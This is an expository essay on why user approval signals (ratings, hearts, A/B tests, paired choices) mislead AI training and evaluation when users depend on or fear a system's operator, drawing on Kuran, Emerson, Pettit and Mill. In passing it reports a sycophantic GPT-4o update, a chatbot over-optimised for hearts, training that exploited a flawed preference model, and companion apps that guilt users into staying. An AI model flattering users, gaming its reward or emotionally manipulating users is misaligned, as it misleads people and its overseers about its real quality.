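# User Approval Under Power Asymmetry: Falsified and Adapted Preferences in AI Feedback

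## What user approval is taken to show

In work on artificial intelligence, user approval is evidence that people like what an AI system does for them. Companies collect a lot of it through thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers, survey replies and return visits. They train systems by rewarding the kinds of answers people approved of, and they judge a new version by checking whether it gets more approval than the old one. Both uses depend on the inference that if users approve of a system, it serves them well.

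The inference weakens under power asymmetry, a relation in which the system or its operator (the company or public body that runs it) can affect the user's interests far more than the user can affect theirs. A user who feels pressured may express a preference that differs from the one they privately hold, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. Another user may approve sincerely, but only because no alternative was available. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Companies record expressed approval, which is what a user reports where the system, its operator or other people may see it. They would like to know private approval, which is the judgement the same user would report if reporting it could have no consequences.

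### The signals and where they go

An approval signal is any recorded sign that a user is satisfied. Most systems that collect these signals are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies turn these models into assistants in a later stage called post-training. Much of that stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Approval signals are one source of the reward.

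A thumbs rating or emoji reaction attaches one bit of information to one answer. Developers can use these signals directly as a reward, or train a second model to predict them and so score answers that nobody has rated. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a predictive model at Meta, using the heart that users of its chatbot can leave on a reply. The model learned to estimate the probability of a heart from a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the reply, and whether it got a heart. They used that estimate as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety scores from expert annotators. The heaviest weighting they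 tried raised hearts by 28 percent in a live test. Optimizing too strongly for this reward also made the chatbot repeatedly sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

Meta could also use the predictor to screen a new version of the chatbot before release. Across ten versions, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users later left. The more usual test is an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version while another keeps the old. OpenAI compares the groups on thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. In April 2025, these results were good for an update that some expert testers thought felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it because of the user data. The update turned out to be sycophantic, more eager to please users than to be candid with them. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said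 that launching it had been the wrong call.

Training relies mainly on comparisons in which a user or a paid rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The interface affects which preferences they can express. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, contrasts Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models that let visitors declare a tie, with an early Anthropic interface whose eight-point scale had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one reply. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In evaluation, the same kind of comparison gives a win rate, the share of pairs in which people favour the new version.

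Satisfaction surveys usually use scores on a scale, which have a smaller part in training. Lambert describes developers keeping them as supplementary data. They matter more in evaluation, where an operator can average them and compare this quarter with the last. A survey usually covers a whole encounter, so a low score doesn't identify which sentence went wrong.

Continued use can be measured without asking users for feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used one model that predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and another that predicted thumbs-ups, to help select machine-written replies as examples for the next round of training. It tried five user signals and kept only these two for that purpose. For evaluation, the team ran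 week-long A/B tests and measured "breadth", roughly how regularly the average user was active, and "depth", the amount of activity among those who were active at all.

Developers often check one of these signals against another. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a rate of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. Retention is reasonable support for hearts, or any other signal, only if people stay because they are satisfied rather than because they have to.

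### From choices to a score

A preference model is a model that learns from human choices to predict which answer people will favour, and then supplies the reward in training. To build one, developers gather a large collection of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. They assume that every answer has a hidden score, u, and that the scores govern the choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

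P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. As A's score rises further above the other, the probability approaches one. A neural network scores each answer together with its prompt, and the developers adjust the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 75 choose A. The gap between the two scores starts at zero, so P, the predicted probability that a person chooses A, is 0.5. In the usual fitting procedure, each choice of A raises the gap by an amount proportional to 1 − P, and each choice of B lowers it by an amount proportional to P. At first the upward push is 75 × 0.5 = 37.5 and the downward push is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the gap widens. It settles when P reaches 0.75, where the pushes cancel (75 × 0.25 = 25 × 0.75). The gap is then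 the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Answers like A now score about 1.1 points higher than answers like B, so reinforcement learning moves the system towards A.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that choices reveal only the differences between answers' scores. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the data as well as 101.1 and 100, so picking the better of two bad answers produces the same data as picking the better of two good ones.

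The gap also doesn't measure how much anyone cares, since in the example it comes entirely from how many people chose each answer. If the 75 slightly preferred A and the other 25 badly needed B, the model would still put A ahead by 1.1. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, object that paired choices record neither the strength of a preference nor the reason for it. The missing reason matters more when raters are subject to someone else's power. The formula treats u as the rater's own valuation, but the fit would be identical if raters had made the same choices because they thought those answers were safe to pick.

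A preference model can also be wrong about the people it imitates. The twelfth version of Meta's characters won 70.7 percent of comparisons judged by a preference model trained on user conversations, well above the usual range. But in the live test, depth of use fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited regions where the preference model was unreliable, and they now treat win rates above 65 percent as a warning. The mistake came to light partly because users were free to chat less.

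### What human feedback still does in 2026

Human approval is no longer the only training signal used in post-training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides reinforcement learning in post-training into three kinds: learning from human feedback; from verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code; and from rubrics, where an AI judge marks an answer against a list of criteria. *PaperGym* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant method for training models to reason. A related technique, constitutional AI, starts from written principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model receives the principles along with two answers and judges which answer fits them better. Its judgements then train a reward model in the usual way. People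 influence this process mainly by drafting the principles.

The large developers still collect human preferences. Anthropic, the company most associated with written principles, states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that post-training aimed at the values in its constitution, but also that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training materials, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists user chats with the Gemini apps as a source of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) allows for training on what people do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, subject to their privacy settings. Neither summary gives the weight of users' approval relative to the other sources.

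*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between automatic checks, which are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check, and preference models, which apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque. A unit test can show that code fails, but no similar test can show whether a letter explained a refusal fairly or whether advice about a debt was good. For such work, developers still rely on what people like or on an AI judge. Businesses also pay for human preference tests as a form of evaluation. By Lambert's account, Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell these tests to businesses.

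### Four premises

Conitzer and colleagues ask how the judgements people express relate to their actual preferences. Training on human feedback assumes that people's choices reflect a true reward, apart from some noise. Inferring from users' approval that a system serves them well requires four premises.

1. **Expressed approval matches private approval.** Power breaks this when users expect, correctly or not, that disapproval will bring a penalty.
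2. **Private approval was not bent by a lack of alternatives or by the system itself.** A powerful operator can close off the alternatives, and a system that people must use has time to shape the standard they judge it by.
3. **Those who answer stand for those who do not.** The people with most to lose may keep silent, or give up before anyone asks them.
4. **The user knows enough when rating.** The operator decides how much the user gets to see of the system's errors and of the options it passed over.

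These premises are doubtful even when power plays little part. Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages in Han and colleagues' data received a heart, and the hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. Every other message went into the training data as one without a heart, whatever the reason. Paid raters fill the gap only if they resemble users, and Han and colleagues doubt that annotators who work from a company's guidelines do.

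Another problem is that different users rate different kinds of answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they get. Lay users ask different questions and never see such answers. A preference model trained on both groups' ratings may learn that users in general like jargon, even though only the experts rated it.

As for knowledge, Han and colleagues noticed that their heart predictor sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, since people seldom reward a system for turning them down. In these cases, the user's immediate reaction didn't reflect the quality of the service, even though no one had pressured the user.

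Power pushes raters' errors in one direction. More ratings fix most of the problem when errors are random, but if fear inclines most raters the same way, more ratings only make the wrong answer more precise. Conitzer and colleagues discuss raters who misreport, but their example is a rater trying to gain influence. Two people give a reply 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves a 3, enters 0 to drag the average from 5 down to 4. Using the median prevents this, since it stays at 6 either way. It wouldn't help against fear, because the median rises when most raters inflate their scores.

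### A claimant and a programmer

To illustrate the difference, suppose a state agency uses an AI assistant to handle disability benefit claims. The assistant questions the claimant in a chat window, reads the medical documents and drafts a recommendation, which an official signs or changes. After the chat ends but before any decision, the agency uses the same window to ask the claimant for a rating from one to five stars. Some claimants also see two versions of an explanation and choose the better one. The agency promises in small print that ratings do not affect claims.

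A programmer who pays monthly for an AI coding assistant and has a rival installed in the same editor can switch in a minute. The programmer has an exit option, which is a real and affordable way to stop using a system or to get the same service elsewhere. The claimant has none, because no other office pays this benefit. The claimant is in a position of dependence, which means needing something that the system provides and that the person can't easily get elsewhere.

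A programmer risks nothing by giving a thumbs-down. A claimant enters the rating in the same window that produces the recommendation, and has to trust the small print's promise that a low rating won't be held against them, with no way to check it. The promise may be entirely true, but five stars are still the cautious choice for anyone who isn't sure.

The programmer and the claimant differ even more in what their continued use shows. A programmer who opens the same assistant every morning has passed over a competitor, so the return is some evidence of preference. The claimant comes back because the agency has asked for another document. The benefits assistant could score very well on replies within ten minutes and users active in the second week, whatever its quality. Claimants who found the questions humiliating and abandoned the claim would never reach the star rating, and a measure like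 Meta's depth, which averages only over active users, would leave them out once they had gone.

The programmer and the claimant also differ in what they know. The programmer runs the code and sees within seconds whether the tests pass. The claimant has not seen the draft, probably doesn't know the eligibility rules, and has no idea what a competent official would have recommended from the same papers. A courteous assistant that overlooked a decisive letter from the hospital would get the same rating as one that found it. A claimant who has spent years dealing with offices that never answered the phone may also be sincerely delighted by any system that replies at once, so their approval would reflect the offices as much as the assistant.

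The contrast has limits. Code can pass its tests and still have a security hole, and many programmers use whatever tool their employer bought. The claimant's five-star rating may also be sincere and deserved, but the agency can't tell that from the rating.

The agency could still train a model on these choices without being an AI company. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that takes prompts with pairs of responses, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred, and tunes a Gemini model to make the preferred kind more likely. The agency already has such pairs because claimants chose between explanations while they waited for a decision on their money.

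## How dependence and fear give a system power over its raters

### Power as the other party's dependence

The claimant has nowhere else to go, and the programmer does. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power on that kind of difference. Emerson objected to calling a person or an organisation simply "powerful", because someone who dominates one person may give way to another. Power belongs to a relation between two parties, each of them a person or a group. On this account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

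P_AB = D_BA

A's power over B, P_AB, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A, D_BA, rises with how much B wants something that A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives matters too, so a rival service that B can't afford leaves B as dependent as before. Emerson gives only the direction of these effects and treats how they combine as an empirical question.

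Dependence is usually mutual. The benefits agency needs documents and would like good ratings from claimants, but it has thousands of them and can do without any one. Emerson calls the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A, P_AB − P_BA, A's power advantage. Power asymmetry grows with this advantage.

Power in this sense is a potential that A has even when demanding nothing, though it becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse. An agency that has never punished anyone for a low rating may still be able to, so its clean record doesn't show that claimants rated freely.

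Emerson also lists four ways an unequal relation can become more balanced. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, find it elsewhere, join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to, or give the stronger party status so that it values the relation more. A good rating gives an agency a little status, and a claimant has little else that the agency wants.

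Emerson separates these four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes their own values so that complying hurts less. In his example, a young woman with strict morals badly wants to date, and she revises her morals to keep seeing a man who also dates other women. She feels better, but the man has as much power over her as before. A claimant who came to see humiliating questions as reasonable would have made the same adjustment, and the agency's ratings would go up.

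### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers disappointed by a service can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A cancelled subscription is exit, and a thumbs-down is voice. Hirschman thought exit tends to weaken voice, because people who leave no longer complain. Public school officials might even welcome the quiet after the most critical parents move their children to private schools.

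People who cannot leave a service have the strongest reason to want it improved, but complaining is riskier for them and less likely to work. If a software company treated a programmer worse for complaining, the programmer would switch products and the company would lose a customer. A claimant would have to go on dealing with the agency they had annoyed, and the agency could ignore the complaint without losing business.

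Hirschman later wrote that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had treated exit, or leaving, as generally requiring no sacrifice except where loyalty held people back, and voice, or complaining, as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. People who depend on the system they complain about may also be harmed for having complained.

### Dependence without fear, and fear without dependence

Emerson's definition covers threats, since anyone whom A could harm depends on A's restraint. When interpreting ratings, it helps to distinguish dependence from fear, which is the user's expectation, correct or not, that disapproval will bring a penalty. Some users have one without the other, and their approval is unreliable in different ways.

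| | Fears a penalty for disapproving | Fears no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the system | Benefit claimant: may give five stars to be safe, and returns whatever the quality | Companion-app user: may praise the app sincerely, and stays partly because leaving would hurt |
| Doesn't depend on it | Call-centre worker whose calls a program scores: may call the scores fair, and would be glad to see the program go | Programmer with a rival tool installed: can rate candidly, and leaves if dissatisfied |

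Companion apps simulate a friend, a partner or a therapist. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that these apps fill a gap left by shrinking mental health care and community services, and that some lonely users find them more dependable than human friends. In Emerson's terms, such users badly want companionship and have few other sources of it. Muldoon and Parke grant that a company can profit by offering something users value, but they think its interests conflict with those of users once deeper attachment brings in more revenue at the expense of users' wellbeing. They argue from theory and don't estimate how many users reach that point.

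Guilt can make it hard to leave a companion app, even when leaving takes one tap. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account. Some companions make this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. One user, who had read that deletion would erase the companion, worried about how it would go on without them. Knox and colleagues use these reports to illustrate hypotheses that still need testing. If the pattern is common, continued use of a companion app partly measures guilt. A user might also withhold a thumbs-down to spare the companion's feelings, which would make the rating kinder than their judgement even if they expected no penalty.

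The call-centre worker needs nothing from the scoring program, but if its scores decide who gets the good shifts and a form then asks whether they are fair, "yes" is the safe answer. The worker belongs in that cell of the table only if other jobs are available. A worker who couldn't replace the wage would depend on the employer that runs the program, and would be much closer to the claimant. A job applicant interviewed by an AI system falls somewhere in between. Other employers exist, but the interview is the only way into this job, and an applicant who receives a feedback form before the decision has reason to answer cautiously.

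Some users may fear that the assistant will remember criticism or become less helpful after it. Others may fear that an official or a manager will read the rating. A companion-app user may worry that the company will withdraw the product if its ratings fall. These fears distort ratings just as much when they are groundless, for example because the assistant keeps no memory between chats or the official never opens the file.

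### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains why unused power can still matter. For Pettit, one party dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, misrepresenting it, attaching a penalty to it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire an employee for political speech but lets the employee speak freely at election time. The employee can speak freely only because the employer permits it. Similarly, if the agency can punish low ratings, a claimant who gives one star may get a worse decision for it.

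People meet Pettit's "eyeball test" for adequate protection if they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. When both sides can plainly see this power, Pettit expects it to produce the fear or deference it justifies. On a feedback form, deference would look like flattery and fear like self-censorship.

This is a claim about what people have reason to do, and Pettit allows for exceptions. Timid people may be afraid without good reason, and defiant people may speak out even when they have good reason to be afraid. Unchecked power therefore makes a five-star rating weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular rating is false.

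High ratings can also come from relief. Pettit compares domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, standing below another person in a hierarchy. In Kolodny's account, one way of submitting to a stronger party is to feel grateful that it hasn't used its power. A claimant who expected the assistant to cut off their payments might sincerely give it five stars when the payments continue. They would feel the same gratitude in an anonymous survey, so privacy alone wouldn't correct for it.

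It is less clear that software can dominate anyone. Pettit holds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power, because an agent unaware of its means of interfering can't really use them. On that view, benefits software without this awareness doesn't dominate anyone, even if it affects many claims. The agency using it still can, because Pettit counts collective bodies as agents. Kolodny's concept of subordination applies to neither the software nor the agency, since it covers only relations between individual human beings.

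This disagreement is about which relations are objectionable, and someone interpreting ratings doesn't need to settle it. The claimant's caution depends on what they think a low rating could lead to. A rule that sent low raters to a slower queue would do the same damage as a grudge, even though a program can't hold one.

Being able to sue the operator does help, since domination comes in degrees and legal limits can reduce it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Pettit doesn't ask for complete protection, and thinks that social norms or concern for reputation are sometimes enough to restrain the powerful. But a claimant would have to discover that the rating had affected the decision, prove it in court, and manage without the money in the meantime. Pettit also observes that security removes people's motive for fear only if they know about it, so protections in the agency's small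 print wouldn't ease the fear of a claimant who never read it.

### What people say to the powerful

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), called what subordinates say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say among themselves the hidden transcript. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) mentions his use of a George Eliot scene in which Mrs Poyser, a tenant farmer's wife, confronts the squire. Most people in her position say such things only in private. Scott expected the public performance to become more stereotyped as the gap in power widens, or, in the short version Cochrane quotes in *Thought Provokers*, "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask."

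If Scott is right, thousands of five-star ratings that repeat the same few polite phrases could come from frightened claimants as easily as from delighted ones. Conversations among claimants would be better evidence of what they think.

Scott's distinction applies to software if users think that somebody reads the logs. It applies less well where users have no one to talk to in private. Tenants on an estate knew one another, but a claimant using a chat window alone may never meet another claimant, and an employer can still see what workers write to each other on its own system. Scott was also writing about slavery, serfdom and caste. A customer who can sue a company has far less to fear than a serf, so Scott's rule predicts that the customer will hide less.

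John Stuart Mill had made a related argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he rejected the claim that women accepted the rule of men without complaint. Many women complained in books and in petitions to Parliament, he wrote, and nobody could know how many more kept quiet. A wife who reported her husband's violence went back to living under his power, so complaining brought more violence. Mill concluded that women had given little testimony about themselves and that this little was "mostly suborned", meaning corrupted by pressure or reward.

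Mill thought that even honest people tend, without noticing, to show their best side to someone they look up to. An affectionate father, for example, often doesn't know about traits that his son's friends know well. If Mill is right, raters could give misleading feedback without lying, so we would learn little by asking them whether they answered honestly.

Mill also observed that people under a long-established power begin by complaining about its abuse, not about the power itself. An agency could therefore receive many complaints about misread letters and none about having to deal with a machine, even if claimants had not accepted the machine.

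Some of this reasoning assumes that the master has feelings. A wife may fear that her husband will think less of her, but a program may have no opinion of its user. Users can still react as if it did. Muldoon and Parke describe people who respond emotionally to a companion they know is artificial. Mill's point about retaliation applies even to a master without feelings, as long as the person who complained must return to it. Fear of retaliation also limits what a right to sue can do. Laws against violent husbands already existed, but Mill reported that wives hardly ever dared to use them. A claimant who will need the agency again next year has a milder version of the same problem.

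Mill's premises support only the conclusion that approval given under someone's power is weak evidence in either direction. Someone who goes further, discounting every contented user and believing every unhappy one, will always find oppression. To learn more, an operator has to look at evidence that users gave when they were not under that power.

### What surveys have found

Surveys about fear of AI mostly ask about manners. The best-known figure comes from a poll by the publisher Future in December 2024. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported that 12 percent of respondents were polite to AI in case of a robot uprising. According to Novyny.LIVE's *Afraid of a machine uprising*, the sample was 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom.

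It is unclear whether the 12 percent describes polite US users of AI or all US users. Government Technology's *How many people are polite to AI* applies it to polite users, but EnterpriseAM's *Why we're polite to an AI that doesn't care* attributes fear to 18 percent of polite users. Both figures could come from the same data, since 67 percent of US users were polite, and 18 percent of 67 percent is 12 percent of all US users. Only about half of the US respondents used AI, so on either reading the US figure rests on roughly 20 to 30 people, some of whom were presumably joking.

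Other polls are larger but offer no more direct evidence. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a poll of 2,000 Americans, found that 39 percent expect people's past behaviour towards AI to count in some way one day. The figure doesn't show that anyone acts on this belief. The firm also ran a poll for the training company TripleTen, of 2,000 US office workers who use AI. The Miami Herald reported that 86 percent say "please" and "thank you" to it. Some thought courtesy produces better answers, some wanted to keep up their own manners, and some joked about survival.

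KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* covers a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in June and July 2025, in which 43 percent said they regularly use words like "please". The gap between 43 and 86 percent suggests that the results depend heavily on wording and sampling. Saying "please" to a chatbot is also very different from overrating it. Experiments that compare what people tell a computer about its performance with what they say elsewhere are more direct evidence about approval.

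The evidence on dependence is somewhat better. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), at Elon University, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 500 users of language models in January 2025, with a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points. A third had felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking things through, and 23 percent said relying on a model's information had led them into a significant mistake or bad decision. Dependence here means a habit of relying on the tool, which overlaps only partly with dependence in Emerson's sense, since many of these users could have used a competitor's tool just as easily.

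None of these polls singled out people over whom an AI system had power, such as benefit claimants, workers scored by software, or applicants interviewed by AI. Their published results also don't show how many people rated a system higher than they thought it deserved out of fear. For people under an AI system's power, the claim that fear inflates approval rests on the theories above and on analogy with other unequal relationships. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

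### "Most users can leave"

Most people who use AI aren't in the claimant's position. They can usually choose among several chatbots, some of them free, and nothing happens to them if they click thumbs-down, so fear probably has little effect on the ratings of an ordinary consumer chatbot. Some users are less free to leave than they seem, because an employer chose the tool or because they feel guilty about deleting a companion. Even so, most users of a coding assistant or a search chatbot are closer to the programmer than to the claimant.

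The objection doesn't apply to services that some users can leave and others can't. Imagine a service with 1,000 users, 800 of whom have an alternative. A quarter of each group dislikes the service. The 200 dissatisfied users who have an alternative could complain safely, but they leave. Of the 800 users who remain, 50 are dissatisfied, and none of those 50 can leave. If everyone answered a survey honestly, it would show about 6 percent dissatisfaction. If the 50 were afraid to admit their dissatisfaction, it would show none, although a quarter of the original users disliked the service.

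An operator that counts departures would notice the missing 200, as Meta noticed when people chatted less with its characters, but an operator that looks only at ratings from current users would miss them. Where nobody can leave, there are no departures to count. Some men feared that women would refuse to marry if other occupations were open to them. Mill answered that people who think their offer attractive don't make it the only one available, and his answer also fits services that users can't leave.

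### Paid annotators

Paid raters who compare answers for training aren't waiting for the model to decide a claim and don't need its advice, so they can call an answer terrible without expecting the model or its operator to punish them. In Emerson's terms, they depend on the client or the platform that gives them work, and they are less dependent when they can find other work.

That dependence can also distort their choices, but in a different direction. If a client can reject work or stop sending it, an annotator has reason to pick the answer that the client's guidelines seem to favour, or the one that other annotators will probably pick. Annotators would then approve whatever they think the client wants. They could give extra praise to cautious or long answers, or could equally mark the client's own model harshly if the guidelines reward finding faults.

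A benefits agency could therefore hire annotators to compare its assistant's explanations and get judgements that aren't affected by the claimants' fear. But the annotators would be judging somebody else's claim, and an explanation that reads well to someone with nothing at stake may leave a claimant not knowing which document to send next.

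## Preference falsification: saying one thing and thinking another

The claimant who would privately give the benefits assistant two stars, but gives it five to be safe, is falsifying a preference. Kuran introduced the term in a 1987 article on why widely disliked policies can look popular, and built a general theory around it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In the book, he uses the terms "public preference" and "private preference", which Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes. For a rating, the public preference is expressed approval and the private preference is private approval.

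Kuran wrote about communism, caste and affirmative action. His theory also applies to ratings because it explains how far people's answers move under pressure, and why a crowd that has kept quiet for years may suddenly speak out.

### What a rating can gain or cost

In the 1995 book, a person deciding what to say weighs three kinds of utility, the economist's word for how much someone values a result. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome. For example, a claimant may want the agency to fix the assistant and would benefit if it did. Reputational utility comes from how other people respond to what the person says, such as an official's goodwill or grudge. Expressive utility comes from speaking one's mind. Someone who gives five stars after a humiliating interview may lose expressive utility by feeling like a coward.

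Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates the theory with a scale from 0 to 100. A person privately prefers 30, but others would respond best if that person declared 70. Someone who cares little about reputation will declare 30, while most people will probably declare something in between.

Intrinsic utility usually drops out of the decision, because one answer hardly affects the outcome. Suppose the agency averages 10,000 ratings on a 100-point scale. A claimant who reports 30 instead of 90 lowers the average by 0.006 points. That won't get the assistant fixed, however much the claimant wants it fixed, and any penalty would fall on that claimant alone. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, made the same assumption about citizens and their governments. Each person has so little influence that they take the political outcome as given, and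 they choose a public position y to maximise

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the private preference, R is reputational utility, and N is the value of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The outcome doesn't appear in the formula, so every claimant could rationally rate the assistant highly while wanting it gone.

The assumption fails when a single rating matters. If the agency tests a new version on twelve claimants, the same change from 90 to 30 lowers the average by five points. Users have even more reason to care about the outcome when an assistant adapts to each user's ratings. Rasmusen made this point about politics, where people in small groups know that their speeches and votes may well decide the result.

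### The claimant's score

To put numbers on this, suppose a claimant's private score for the assistant is 30 and the safest score to report is 90. Let e be the weight the claimant puts on honesty and r the weight on safety. A simple illustrative form, which is not Kuran's own, makes the discomfort of reporting a score y grow with the square of its distance from each of these points:

discomfort = e(y − 30)² + r(y − 90)²

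Setting the derivative to zero gives e(y − 30) + r(y − 90) = 0, so the least uncomfortable score is

y = (30e + 90r) / (e + r)

This is a weighted average of the honest score and the safe one. With e = 2 and r = 1, the claimant reports 50. If the agency then moves the rating form next to the claimant's name and case number, r might rise to 4, and the claimant would report 70 even though the assistant hasn't improved and the claimant's opinion of it hasn't changed.

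An agency that receives a 70 can't infer that the claimant's private score is 30. A claimant under no pressure who thinks the assistant deserves 70 would report the same number, and so would a claimant with a private score of 50 who gives honesty and safety equal weight. To recover the private score, the agency would have to know e and r, which it doesn't observe.

Pressure also shrinks the difference between the scores reported for good and bad service. Suppose a better version of the assistant would earn a private score of 60 from the same claimant. With e = 2 and r = 4, the reported scores are 70 for the old version and 80 for the new one, so a real gain of 30 points looks like a gain of 10.

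The shift is gradual on a 100-point scale, but not on a form with only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Suppose thumbs-up counts as 100 and thumbs-down as 0. The claimant then clicks whichever is closer to the score they would have reported, so the answer flips at 50. With e = 2, raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the score from 48.6 to 51.3, a small change on the scale but enough to turn a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up.

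The claimants who most dislike the assistant hold out longest as pressure rises. Someone whose private score is 30 clicks thumbs-up once the pressure, r, passes 1, while someone whose score is 10 does so only when r passes 2. The remaining thumbs-downs therefore come from a smaller and angrier group, which an agency could easily dismiss as a few cranks.

Kuran's 1989 model is more like the button than the scale. People in it end up supporting either the government or the opposition, because he assumes that neither side rewards anyone in the middle. He contrasts it with an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people gain nothing from integrity and change sides as soon as the rewards favour it. Kuran thought that Iran in 1978 and 1979 counted against Tullock's theory. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini as the Shah's defeat became likely, but not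 all at once, and some held out at great risk even after the Shah had fallen.

### Thresholds and sudden reversals

So far, the weight r has been a fixed number. In Kuran's theory, the pressure on each person depends on what everyone else is saying, because supporters of a position reward one another with company and a sense of importance. Opposing a government alone is much more dangerous and lonely than opposing it along with half the country. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before that person will join.

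Kuran used a hypothetical society of ten people in 1991 to show how much can depend on one person's threshold, the share of the society that must openly oppose the government before that person will too. The thresholds, in percent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person at 0 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, which puts open opposition at 10 percent. The next two people need to see 20 percent, so they stay quiet, and so does everyone above them, leaving one dissenter.

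If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, perhaps because of a bad week at work, that person joins the first and opposition reaches 20 percent. That meets the third person's threshold, and when they join, opposition reaches 30 percent, which meets the fourth's. This continues until nine people are in open opposition and only the person with a threshold of 100 holds out. An observer who counted dissenters beforehand would have found one in each society.

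Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Khomeini predicted victory in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. Kuran attributes the surprise to Iranians who wanted change but hid their views from the government, the opposition and each other.

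The historical record is consistent with this account, but also with others. Brichoux and Johnson (2002), in *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action*, discuss two rival explanations for the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. People may have learned from the protests that their governments were bad, or they may have already known that and learned that the governments would give in. Brichoux and Johnson find the second explanation more convincing. All three accounts predict a sudden collapse, so a researcher would need to know what people privately thought beforehand to tell them apart. One possible source is a list experiment, a survey method that estimates how many people hold a view without revealing whether any one person holds it.

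Private discontent isn't enough to start the process. In one case Kuran worked through in 1989, a fifth of the population wholly supports the opposition's programme in private, yet nobody supports it openly, because nobody gains by going first. But if people came to expect more than 15 percent to support it openly, everyone would end up doing so. Kuran suggested that news of how many people had been pretending could raise expectations that far.

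### Where AI products could see a cascade

Thresholds matter only if people can see what others are saying. Users of a companion app can read its app store reviews and its forum. Call-centre workers may share a staff channel where someone finally writes that the scoring program is unfair. In such places, one complaint can make the next one easier, and a product with years of good reviews could lose its reputation in a week.

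None of this applies to ratings that no other user sees. If ten claimants had the ten thresholds, including the lowered one, and each rated the assistant in a private chat window, the claimant at 0 would give one star. The claimant at 10 would do the same after seeing one other dissenter, but would see none and give five. The process would stop there, with one bad rating. Discontent among claimants could grow for years without a sudden change in ratings to reveal it, and publishing the average would only lead each unhappy claimant to believe that almost everyone else was satisfied.

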